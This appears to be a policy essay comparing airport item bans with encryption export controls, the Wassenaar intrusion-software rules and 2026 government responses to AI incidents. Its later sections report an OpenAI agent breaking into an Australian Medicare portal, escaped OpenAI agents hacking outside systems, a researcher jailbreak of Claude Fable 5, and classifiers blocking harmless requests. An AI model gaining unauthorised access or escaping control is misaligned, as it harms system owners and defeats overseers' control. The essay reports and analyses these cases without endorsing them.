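Gregg was speaking in a debate on a spending bill, just after Senator Ernest Hollings had complained that the airport security standards announced the day before did not go far enough (Congressional Record, 2001). Gregg recalled that when he asked Louis Freeh, then the director of the FBI, what the bureau's biggest problem was, Freeh more or less answered that it was encryption. Gregg said manufacturers had refused to help, mostly for competitive reasons, although they had an obligation to do so "as a matter of citizenship". Investigators would still need probable cause and court oversight to get the keys.

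*Congress considers encryption restrictions in response to attacks* (McCullagh, 2001) reported Gregg's first speech as a call for "a global prohibition" on encryption products without backdoors (built-in access for the government). That overstates the speech, which asked for cooperation and never mentioned a ban. Gregg went further six days later in *How to Address the Threat That Confronts Us Today* (Gregg, 2001), which called for "a new regime". Any company that sold encryption anywhere in the world would have to comply with it to sell anything in the United States.

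Senator Judd Gregg's plans for a bill kept changing. On September 18 an aide said the senator had no plans "at the present" to introduce one, according to a note published with Gregg's *H.R. 2500* (2001), a copy of the first speech. Three days later McCullagh reported in *Sen. Judd Gregg is drafting anti-encryption legislation* (2001) that Gregg was preparing one. Gregg then told The New York Times that he would wait to see the anti-terrorism bill that Attorney General John Ashcroft was drafting.

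*Sen. Gregg changes his mind, won't introduce anti-encryption bill* (McCullagh, 2001) reported that the same aide said on October 16 that Gregg had "no intention" of introducing a bill. The proposal had lasted 33 days. Ashcroft's bill became the Patriot Act ten days later. It widened the government's surveillance powers but did not require backdoors.

### Why encryption was harder to ban than knives

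Part of the explanation is legal. The FAA could already issue emergency orders to American airlines and airports. Gregg needed a new law, and because foreign companies also made encryption products, he needed other countries' cooperation. The Clinton administration had already appointed David Aaron, an official with the rank of ambassador, to win foreign support for government access, but it eventually gave up.

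People were also already using strong encryption. *New encryption laws for e-mail unlikely*, a San Francisco Chronicle story excerpted by HITB (2001), reported that American policy let anyone send email in codes that the National Security Agency could not break. A new law could have changed the next version of a product, but a terrorist could have kept using the old one. Airport officers, by contrast, can enforce a ban on knives that people already own, because passengers have to bring them through screening.

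Businesses depended on encryption, too. In *Efforts to Limit Encryption Are Bad for Security*, Schneier (2001) argued that the limits would do little against terrorists and would make critical infrastructure less secure. According to a summary of *Techies Urge Senator To Drop Encryption Key Plan* (Krebs, 2001), privacy advocates wrote to Gregg that a store of everyone's keys would be dangerous if somebody broke into it. Taking a passenger's pocket knife leaves nobody else on the plane less protected, but a backdoor for the police could have exposed every customer of the product to anyone who found it.

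Finally, opponents of encryption limits were ready to fight them, while nobody had spent the 1990s defending the right to carry scissors on planes. McCullagh wrote on September 13 that privacy advocates had worried for nearly a decade that a terrorist attack might lead Congress to ban encryption. Within three weeks, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2001), had sent Gregg a letter objecting to his plan to "roll back important reforms".

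It is hard to say which of these reasons decided the matter. CCIA noted that Gregg retreated after its letter, but that doesn't show the letter caused the retreat. A simpler explanation is that encryption had no publicly confirmed link to the attacks. Passengers and crew had phoned from the hijacked planes to report knives, but the FBI had not said publicly whether the hijackers used encryption. Philip Zimmermann, who created the popular encryption program PGP, told the Times he would be surprised if they had not, but he was guessing. The episode shows that a huge attack does not automatically bring limits on every dual-use item that worries officials. It is weaker evidence about what happens to software that everyone knows the attackers used.

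A British law passed in 2000 had taken a narrower approach. It allowed agencies to demand the keys to particular intercepted messages, with up to two years in prison for anyone who refused, but did not require backdoors in products. LinuxSecurity's *Former FBI chief takes on encryption* reports that Freeh, who had left the FBI by then, cited this law when he complained that American police still had no legal means of dealing with encryption.

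### The export fight of the 1990s

The reforms that CCIA defended had ended a long dispute over exports. Until late 1996 the United States classed most encryption products as munitions, and companies needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad. These controls grew out of Cold War policy rather than a single incident, so they are evidence about how long limits last, but not about how a government reacts to an attack.

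The main limit was on key length. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. A computer that tries a billion keys a second needs about 18 minutes to go through every 40-bit key, a little over two years for 56 bits and about 585 years for 64. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export products with 40-bit keys but had trouble getting permission for much stronger ones, so some sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad.

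The limit on encryption strength resembled the FAA's old four-inch limit on knives, which was also easy to check and let people carry the less dangerous version. But a shorter knife can still cut string, while encryption that a computer can break in minutes is of little use even to an honest customer.

Officials also wanted access to encrypted data at home. eWeek's *Banning Encryption Tools Will Do Nothing To Hamper Terrorists* described Gregg's proposal as a revival of key escrow, a failed plan from the early 1990s that would have given the government access to copies of encryption keys. In 1997, after lobbying by Freeh, a House committee approved a bill to ban the manufacture, distribution or import of any encryption product without a backdoor, according to Zeus News' *Congress Mulls Stiff Crypto Laws*. The bill never became law, but it got further in a year without a major attack than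 Gregg's plan did after September 11. Other members of Congress wanted looser export rules. In October 1997, Lott (1997), in *Encryption*, told the Senate he hoped to settle the question within two months, but it took more than two years.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the instructions as a programmer writes them. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. A district court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in May 1999.

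People often cite *Bernstein* for more than it settled. The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, for example, uses the Ninth Circuit's ruling to argue that the government may not control AI models. But the court withdrew that ruling in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place because the government changed its rules first. Still, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. American export rules also exempt published software, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects that exemption with free-speech values.

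In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most of these controls, let companies export ordinary retail encryption with keys of any length to most countries after one technical review. By then the restrictions were costing American companies sales, foreign products were replacing theirs, and the government was losing in court. Any of these might eventually have been enough to get the controls loosened.

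The government narrowed the encryption rules but did not abolish them. In 2015 mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits still needed a government review before a company could export it freely, and exporters still sent some of the paperwork to Fort Meade, Maryland, the headquarters of the National Security Agency. Most users would not have known about these requirements. As with scissors, the government kept a size limit but raised it enough that it seldom hindered anyone.

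### What counted as intrusion software

The second software case began with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each member controls exports of those goods under its own laws. In December 2013 the group added tools for what it called "intrusion software" to its lists. Again, no single attack prompted the decision. The worry was that companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against their critics. When the United States finally adopted its version, the Commerce Department said it wanted to keep American companies from "fueling authoritarian practices" (quoted in *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools*, 2021).

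Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the first American draft, gives the definition. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. A program had to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software:

1. Its makers had specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox, which confines a program so that it cannot affect the rest of the computer.
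2. It extracted data, changed data, or altered the normal running of a program so that outsiders could make it carry out their own instructions.

The definition excluded debuggers and tools for working out how existing software functions, among other things, but it did not mention the program's purpose or whether the computer's owner consented. Spyware meets both conditions, and so does a harmless demonstration that a researcher writes to prove that a sandbox has a hole.

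The Wassenaar states had seen some of this problem, so they did not list intrusion software itself. They listed the equipment and software used for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, and the technology required to develop it. In export law, "technology" means know-how, such as instructions and technical explanations.

### How defensive work came under the draft

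The words "operation" and "communication with" were part of the problem. Attackers need software that operates their spyware and communicates with it, but companies that study captured spyware, or that test a client's defences by breaking in with permission, may also need such software. The bureau's draft explicitly listed penetration testing products, the tools for these authorised break-ins, among the things it would control.

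The part about know-how was probably worse. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a browser made in Norway. To get it fixed, she has to explain to the maker how an attacker could use it, and that explanation may be what somebody needs to write intrusion software. Under the draft, the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", so she might need a licence to warn the company privately. She could avoid the licence by publishing everything, since published material is exempt, but then attackers would read it too.

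Exporters would have needed licences for every country except Canada. The bureau promised to look favourably on some applications, including those for American companies' subsidiaries in many countries. By default, it would have refused licences for any item that had or supported "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and that researchers most need to report.

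EFF argued that the draft went further than Wassenaar required. It said the American rule could cover fuzzing (feeding a program random input to see whether it crashes), jailbreaking phones and reporting vulnerabilities, while Britain's version covered none of these. It also read the draft as controlling intrusion software itself, which the listed entries do not clearly say. Export Law Blog (2015) blamed the international definition, which it called overbroad. The same post twice called the controlled item "intrusion detection software", which is a defensive product. This mistake by an export law specialist suggests how easily people confuse offensive and defensive security tools.

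The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments. Its later *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarises three main complaints: that the entries covered more than the governments had intended, that the licences would burden legitimate business, and that the control on know-how "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

These comments came before the American rule had restricted anyone. The bureau could legally have imposed it without asking for comments, because export controls are exempt from the usual requirement to consult. It published a draft because it did not know what effect the rule would have, and it asked companies whether the rule would harm their vulnerability research. The FAA had not consulted anyone about nail clippers, but it had been writing an emergency order.

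### How the control became narrower

The United States decided that it could not fix the problem by editing its own draft, so in 2016 and 2017 it went back to the other Wassenaar members to change the agreement. The members published three changes in December 2017.

| Part of the control | 2013 agreement and 2015 US draft | After December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | For "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For "generation, command and control, or delivery of" it |
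| Know-how for developing it | Controlled | Controlled, except for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response |
| Software that only installs updates | No exemption | Exempt if the system's owner or administrator authorises the update |

Security specialists use "command and control" to mean remotely directing malicious software on somebody else's machine. The term describes what an attacker does much better than "communication with", which could describe almost any contact. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure lets the researcher in Texas explain the flaw to the Norwegian company so that the company can fix it. The exemption for incident response lets people share information about an attack in order to repair the damage.

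In the three changes, the negotiators narrowed the control by rewording the text around the definition of intrusion software and adding exemptions based on purpose. They left the definition itself unchanged. The TSA had done something similar in August 2005, when it kept its ban on pointed scissors but exempted people with ostomies.

The bureau took almost four more years to put the new text into American law. Its rule of October 2021 added a further exemption, License Exception ACE, which made the controls depend much more on who gets the tool and what they will do with it. The exemption allows exports without a licence to most countries, but not to those under the tightest American restrictions. It also excludes government buyers in a longer list of countries, with some exceptions for police and emergency response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Private buyers in countries such as China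 and Russia generally need a licence too, but banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries there can usually get the tools without one. No exporter may use the exemption if it has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without their owners' permission.

Opinions differ on how much the exemption helps. The law firm DLA Piper's note *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) said the exemption depended so much on the facts of each sale that it would be useful only for "a narrow subset of export transactions". The bureau estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year in the new categories would qualify and only 50 would need a licence. But it had no data on those categories, so it extrapolated from general export figures.

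The bureau's estimate of the cost is even less convincing. It expected 170 extra licence applications a year across the new and existing categories. At 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour, they would cost the whole industry $2,520. This covers the time to fill in the form but not the cost of a lawyer to work out whether the company needs a licence. A commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, and the bureau replied that nobody had supplied a better one.

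The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, and the Federal Register (2022) published the final version that May. Only 12 people or organisations had commented, compared with almost 300 in 2015. A fall that large suggests the changes had met most of the objections, although the comment period was somewhat shorter and some critics may have been tired of the subject.

### Compared with the airport list

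| Restriction | Who objected to its breadth | Time until it was narrowed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nail clippers | Passengers | Under 4 weeks | Some officers kept taking them |
| Pointed scissors | People with ostomies, then the TSA itself | 4 years and 3 months | A four-inch limit on blades |
| Encryption exports | Software companies, researchers, privacy groups | Most of the 1990s | Reviews and some licences |
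| Intrusion software | Security researchers and companies | 4 years for the agreement, 8 for the US rule | Licences for some countries and buyers |

The Wassenaar governments took about as long to change three passages of their software rules as the TSA took to allow scissors. The United States could not change the Wassenaar list without a consensus among 41 governments, which is slow to reach, whereas the TSA controlled its own list.

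The delay did less harm to Americans, however. Passengers went without scissors for those four years, while American researchers carried on as before because the 2015 draft never took effect. Europeans were worse off because the European Union had adopted the broad wording in October 2014. If EFF was right about Britain, a narrow reading of that wording protected researchers there, but only as long as officials kept reading it that way.

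The objectors were also better placed than airline passengers to challenge a rule. Security researchers could point to the exact phrase that covered their work and explain what would go wrong, and many worked for companies with lawyers. A passenger who lost a nail file could do little more than complain to the officer. Experts do not always favour a narrower rule, though. Flight attendants, who were also organised and knew the work first-hand, stopped the TSA from allowing small knives in 2013.

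Some details of the rule may still have been too broad. Companies often pay outsiders, including strangers abroad, to report flaws in their products. One commenter warned that companies would now have to check whether such a person worked for a foreign government before discussing a flaw. The bureau agreed that this would sometimes be necessary but kept the requirement, because otherwise a government could get the tools through a middleman. Others said researchers often exchange information about attacks without having a particular flaw to fix, so the exemption for vulnerability disclosure would not cover these exchanges. The bureau thought the control did not apply to most of this work anyway and promised to explain that in its FAQ.

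In the final version, the bureau also added a condition to its separate exemption for encryption products, so that nobody could escape the new rule by adding encryption to a hacking tool. Officials can later apply a control list to things its drafters never had in mind. For example, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested that an AI model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped somebody develop software for cyberattacks.

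## Government responses to AI incidents in 2026

Rozenshtein was writing about a letter the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic on June 12, 2026. The letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from customers worldwide three days after releasing them. In November, the Australian government announced its own plans after an OpenAI system got into a health-data website without permission.

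| Response | Trigger | Reach | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export order on two Anthropic models | A report of a way past one model's safeguards | Every use by foreign nationals; in practice, every use by anyone | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| US framework for government access before release | The hacking ability of an earlier Anthropic model | The most advanced models of companies that take part | Operating, but unpublished |
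| Limited first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | A government request | One series of models | Over; the government cleared a broad launch on July 8 |
| Australian duties for AI developers | Breach of a Medicare data portal | All frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Announced, not yet law |

### The order and the people it covered

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of the same model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong limits on hacking tasks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, Anthropic now needed a licence to give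 either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

Lutnick relied on two existing powers, according to HEAL Security. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a "military-intelligence end user". The bureau took eight years to adopt its rule on intrusion tools, but its order on Fable took effect immediately.

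Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order covered foreign residents and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that American citizens could in theory have kept using the models. But Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time.

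This fits the prediction's second claim, that enforcement goes further than the rule. Like the officers who could not tell butane lighters from others, Anthropic could not tell which users were American, and a wrong guess could have brought criminal penalties. Nothing public shows whether the Commerce Department expected a worldwide shutdown. A congressional letter six days later, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), described the order as a licence requirement on "public distribution", which was its effect in practice.

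Better identity checks could make a future order less disruptive by letting Americans keep their access, but everyone would have to prove who they were before using a chatbot. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality.

### What the government explained

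Reports differ on whether the government gave a reason, probably because Lutnick cited legal grounds but not the facts behind them. Bloomberg found that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws it cited. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. But DW reported that the government had acted after identifying potential vulnerabilities that could allow misuse. Lutnick's later letters refer to "diversion risks", which in export control means the danger that a product will reach the wrong user.

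Anthropic has given the most specific account. On June 12 it said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. By June 30 it had identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to help with software vulnerabilities in a way its safeguards should have prevented.

There is no public evidence that anyone was harmed. Anthropic said it had received no reports of a worrying jailbreak leading to harm. When it repeated the tasks in the Amazon report with other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the report, but it named the models it had tested, so the government could check its results. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office,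 agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The incident behind the order was a report of a weakness. The order is therefore more like the 2017 laptop ban than the 2001 knife ban, because the laptop ban was based on intelligence about a possible method of attack.

The order responded to worry about one kind of task, finding and exploiting software flaws, but it covered every use of the two models, so foreign users lost access to Fable even for work such as translation. It applied only to those two models, both from Anthropic. The company's older models stayed available, as did the competing models that had found the same flaws. By contrast, the FAA's first order after September 11 covered blades of every make but left most other belongings alone.

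### The case for the order

Anthropic's description of the technology is a good argument for acting quickly. The company says that no other model is as good as Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that only the best human specialists can match it. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, and only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. Anthropic also says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that someone is likely to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

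Officials who saw a working jailbreak three days after the launch may not have known whether it was a minor gap or the first sign of a much larger one. If they had waited two weeks for tests and the gap had turned out to be large, attackers could have used that time to break into systems, and nobody could have undone the break-ins. The mistaken withdrawal left users without the model for 19 days. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress, severely criticizes the administration's approach but concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

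This argument justifies a short pause better than it justifies this order. The restriction based on nationality fit the powers Lutnick had but not the reported danger, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. The government had also joined the tests of Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so it already knew something about them. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. That seems right as long as no developer can prevent jailbreaks completely.

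According to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of Rozenshtein's article, Rozenshtein objected that the government has enormous power over frontier AI (the most advanced models) but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and saw the order as an attempt to hurt Anthropic, a company they disliked. Anthropic and the government had been arguing for months over military use of the company's models, and the Defense Department had been trying since February to designate it a "supply chain risk".

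The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken the suspicion that the government had singled Anthropic out. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026), the journalist Timothy Lee treated those limits as the answer to that question. They are only a partial answer, because the government made a request to OpenAI before its launch but threatened Anthropic with prosecution after one. By early August the public also knew that escaped OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked outside systems. No public report describes a comparable export order against OpenAI. But Fortune (2026) linked those hacks partly to an unreleased model, and taking a product away from customers would not have contained that model.

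### How the models came back

On June 26 the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that everyone else still needed approval. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the department knew who would be using it. This was trusted access like PreCheck, except that the government chose the members.

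On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. A licence was "no longer required", according to the letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations, as it had been before the order, while Anthropic discussed with the government which other partners could regain access.

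Published accounts of Lutnick's conditions are fairly general. DW reported that Anthropic agreed to proactively detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. The June 26 letter had already recorded a commitment to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases", and Axios noted that Lutnick did not elaborate.

Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

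- It will give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic gave no end date for any of this. It said the list combined new proposals with work it was already doing, after nearly two years of joint testing with the government, so the order cannot explain the whole list.

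While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safeguard classifier, a program that checks requests to a model, or its answers, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable users whose requests it blocked got an answer from an older model instead. Anthropic promised to reduce these false positives but did not say in the announcement how many there were.

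Programmers lost some harmless uses of Fable because those uses resembled hacking, which is the episode's closest parallel to the treatment of nail clippers at airports. The evidence on the third claim, persistence, is mixed. These losses continued after the order ended, but the legal restriction lasted only 18 days, far less than any of the airport restrictions except the first ban on nail clippers, if there was one. The laptop ban ended similarly, once airlines agreed to inspect devices more closely.

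### The voluntary framework

The other lasting change began before the order on Fable. After Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April, the White House prepared an executive order on the security of frontier AI. Lawfare, a website on national-security law, reports that officials cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand, after phone calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The most prominent objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Another was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

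President Trump signed a revised version of the order on June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. It shortened the period of government access before a model's release, which had been 90 days in the draft. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the final order limits this period to 30 days and that the reviews focus on advanced cyber capabilities and other national-security concerns. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

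The order could not have created one anyway, according to an article in Just Security, another legal website. The administration would have needed a new law or an existing power that the order did not invoke. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic then invoked such a power. It did not make the framework mandatory, but it showed companies what the government could do to a model it was unhappy with.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26, the day Mythos 5 began to return, it introduced the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad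 launch.

The limits on GPT-5.6 are better evidence than the order on Fable for the first claim, that rules spread to things that resemble the original item. There are no public reports that anyone had got past GPT-5.6's safeguards. The government seems to have held it back because it was a powerful model with abilities similar to Fable's. The delay affected every use of GPT-5.6, but it was short, and customers could still use OpenAI's older models.

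According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprinted CNBC story, the administration went further in July and began deciding which companies could use new models early. Developers had previously made that decision. CNBC's two sources were anonymous, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

### A rulebook that few can read

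The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, would see the details, according to a report carried by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Several senators wrote to the administration on August 3 asking for information. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules for AI, objected in Fortune that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know its contents.

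*The Many Open Questions* (2026), which Conner wrote for Lawfare in October, lists questions about the framework, including which models it covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The European Union also kept the text of its liquids rule secret at first, but passengers could see what officers took from them. Outsiders cannot compare the AI framework with its enforcement. If officials ask a company to delay a model the framework does not cover, or to remove a harmless ability from one it does cover, the public may never find out. Smaller developers also cannot prepare for a test they have not seen.

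Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that nothing in the framework restricts an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, once its maker has released it. The framework also doesn't bind Chinese companies, which have little reason to follow it voluntarily. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. But a twelve-day delay is a small handicap, and a month's delay for every major release would be a larger one.

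### Whether this is licensing

Conner argues that the steps add up to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The administration sets the standards for the most powerful models, decides who gets early access and influences when the public gets them. Conner thinks companies cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The centre-right Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on June 26, so the criticism does not come only from the president's opponents.

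The main argument against this view is that the framework has no known penalty for staying out, whereas under an ordinary licensing law it is illegal to sell without a licence. OpenAI could legally have refused to delay GPT-5.6, unless the Commerce Department had then sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received. Whether the framework is voluntary in practice depends on how likely such a letter is, and no company is publicly known to have tested this.

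Early government access also has defenders. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, says that the framework standardises what companies were already doing, since OpenAI had its own programme for giving security specialists a model before its public release. Early access lets the government learn what a model can do in time to protect critical infrastructure. A second article in Just Security praised the executive order for building the tests that a workable mandatory review would need, but criticised it for not making the review binding.

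Conner proposes a law that would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Such a law would have suited the Fable case better than export controls did. Officials could have openly suspended the model for everyone while they checked the Amazon report, and they would have had to disclose their reasons.

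### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The federal government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it later that month and said investigators did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

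On November 10 Albanese announced that the government would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and create a regulator to enforce them. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports six duties and says the government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. Companies would have to assess risks, maintain security controls throughout development and use, give independent evaluators access, and report incidents quickly. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that they would also have to keep disclosing their safety frameworks.

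The proposal is broader than the incident in some ways, because it covers all advanced models from every frontier company, including companies whose agents have never broken into anything. But the duties fall on developers, and none reported so far would forbid the public to use an AI model for coding, biology or anything else. Some of the duties closely match what went wrong. For example, companies would have to report such incidents rapidly, because OpenAI took months to tell the government.

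According to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, Australia was already designing new AI standards in July, when a new Office of AI opened in the prime minister's department, two months before the government learned of the breach. The incident probably made the plan's security duties stricter and easier to pass, but some version of the standards was coming anyway.

Australia had not adopted the duties by early December, as far as public reports show. EconoTimes said the government had set no date for the legislation. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected it in early 2027, although the article's headline describes Australia as already legislating. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach, and it says it has begun to carry them out. Several are only that agencies consider a change.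 The government has not published the full review, which Albanese suggested was for national-security reasons.

There is therefore no Australian enforcement to compare with the rule yet, and no evidence of how long the rule will last. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would be qualified to do the independent testing. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the society's magazine Information Age, reported that the government's AI Safety Institute would do it.

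The break-in did more harm than the jailbreak but drew a milder response. It led to a proposal for reporting and testing, while every user lost access to a model after the jailbreak, which had no known victim. This difference probably reflects the governments' legal powers more than how worried they were. Lutnick could use an export law already in force. Albanese needs Parliament, as Gregg needed Congress in 2001, and the legislative process gives companies and researchers time to object to overly broad wording.

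They may object most to an offence that the review suggested and the government has agreed to consider. A company would commit a crime if it developed a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would not ban any capability, but if the law left "reasonable steps" vague, a developer might stop its agents from doing harmless work on other people's websites for fear of prosecution, much as airport screeners confiscated nail clippers because they feared for their jobs.

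## Limits that AI developers set themselves

AI developers were turning away some harmless work before any government threatened to prosecute them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, three days before the US government's order, and from the first day sent many questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

### How Fable 5 hands over a question

Fable does not answer when one of its safeguard classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, detects a restricted subject. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch.

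Anthropic named three restricted subjects in its launch announcement. In cybersecurity, the classifiers covered most steps of an attack, including writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). In biology and chemistry, earlier Claude models had refused only a narrow set of questions about weapons, but Fable handed over most requests. The third was distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers.

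Anthropic knew that this would catch harmless questions. It includes what it calls a safety margin, so the classifiers also stop requests that are probably harmless but slightly resemble dangerous ones. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers then usually reaches only the harmless material in the margin. For Fable, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. A classifier that stopped a harmless biology question was therefore often working as Anthropic intended, unlike an officer who departed from the published list by taking nail clippers after October 2001.

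Anthropic limited biologists' use of Fable 5, which let programmers have the model sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the classifiers improved.

Anthropic also announced a limit that users would not notice. The company forbids customers to develop competing models with Claude, and it said it would enforce this by making Fable less effective at such work. Willison (2026) quoted the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and believed Anthropic had never announced silent interventions before. Without a notice, users would not know to report false positives.

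### Restrictions without an attack

Developers set most of these limits in anticipation of harm. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter protections against weapons-related misuse before it had determined that its newest model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were needed, and it expected that refining them would take practice.

OpenAI did much the same in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company kept high-risk cybersecurity uses behind extra safeguards because it thought the model had crossed a new risk threshold. Anthropic likewise justified Fable's limits mainly by what the model could do in tests. The limit on distillation is a partial exception, since Anthropic had already found large-scale attempts to copy Claude. The classifier that Anthropic added in June after the Amazon report is another.

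These were broad limits on general-purpose capabilities, and developers set them without the disaster that was predicted to cause them. A developer could also respond to a real disaster very quickly, since Anthropic trained and deployed its June classifier in under three weeks.

### Who ran into the classifiers

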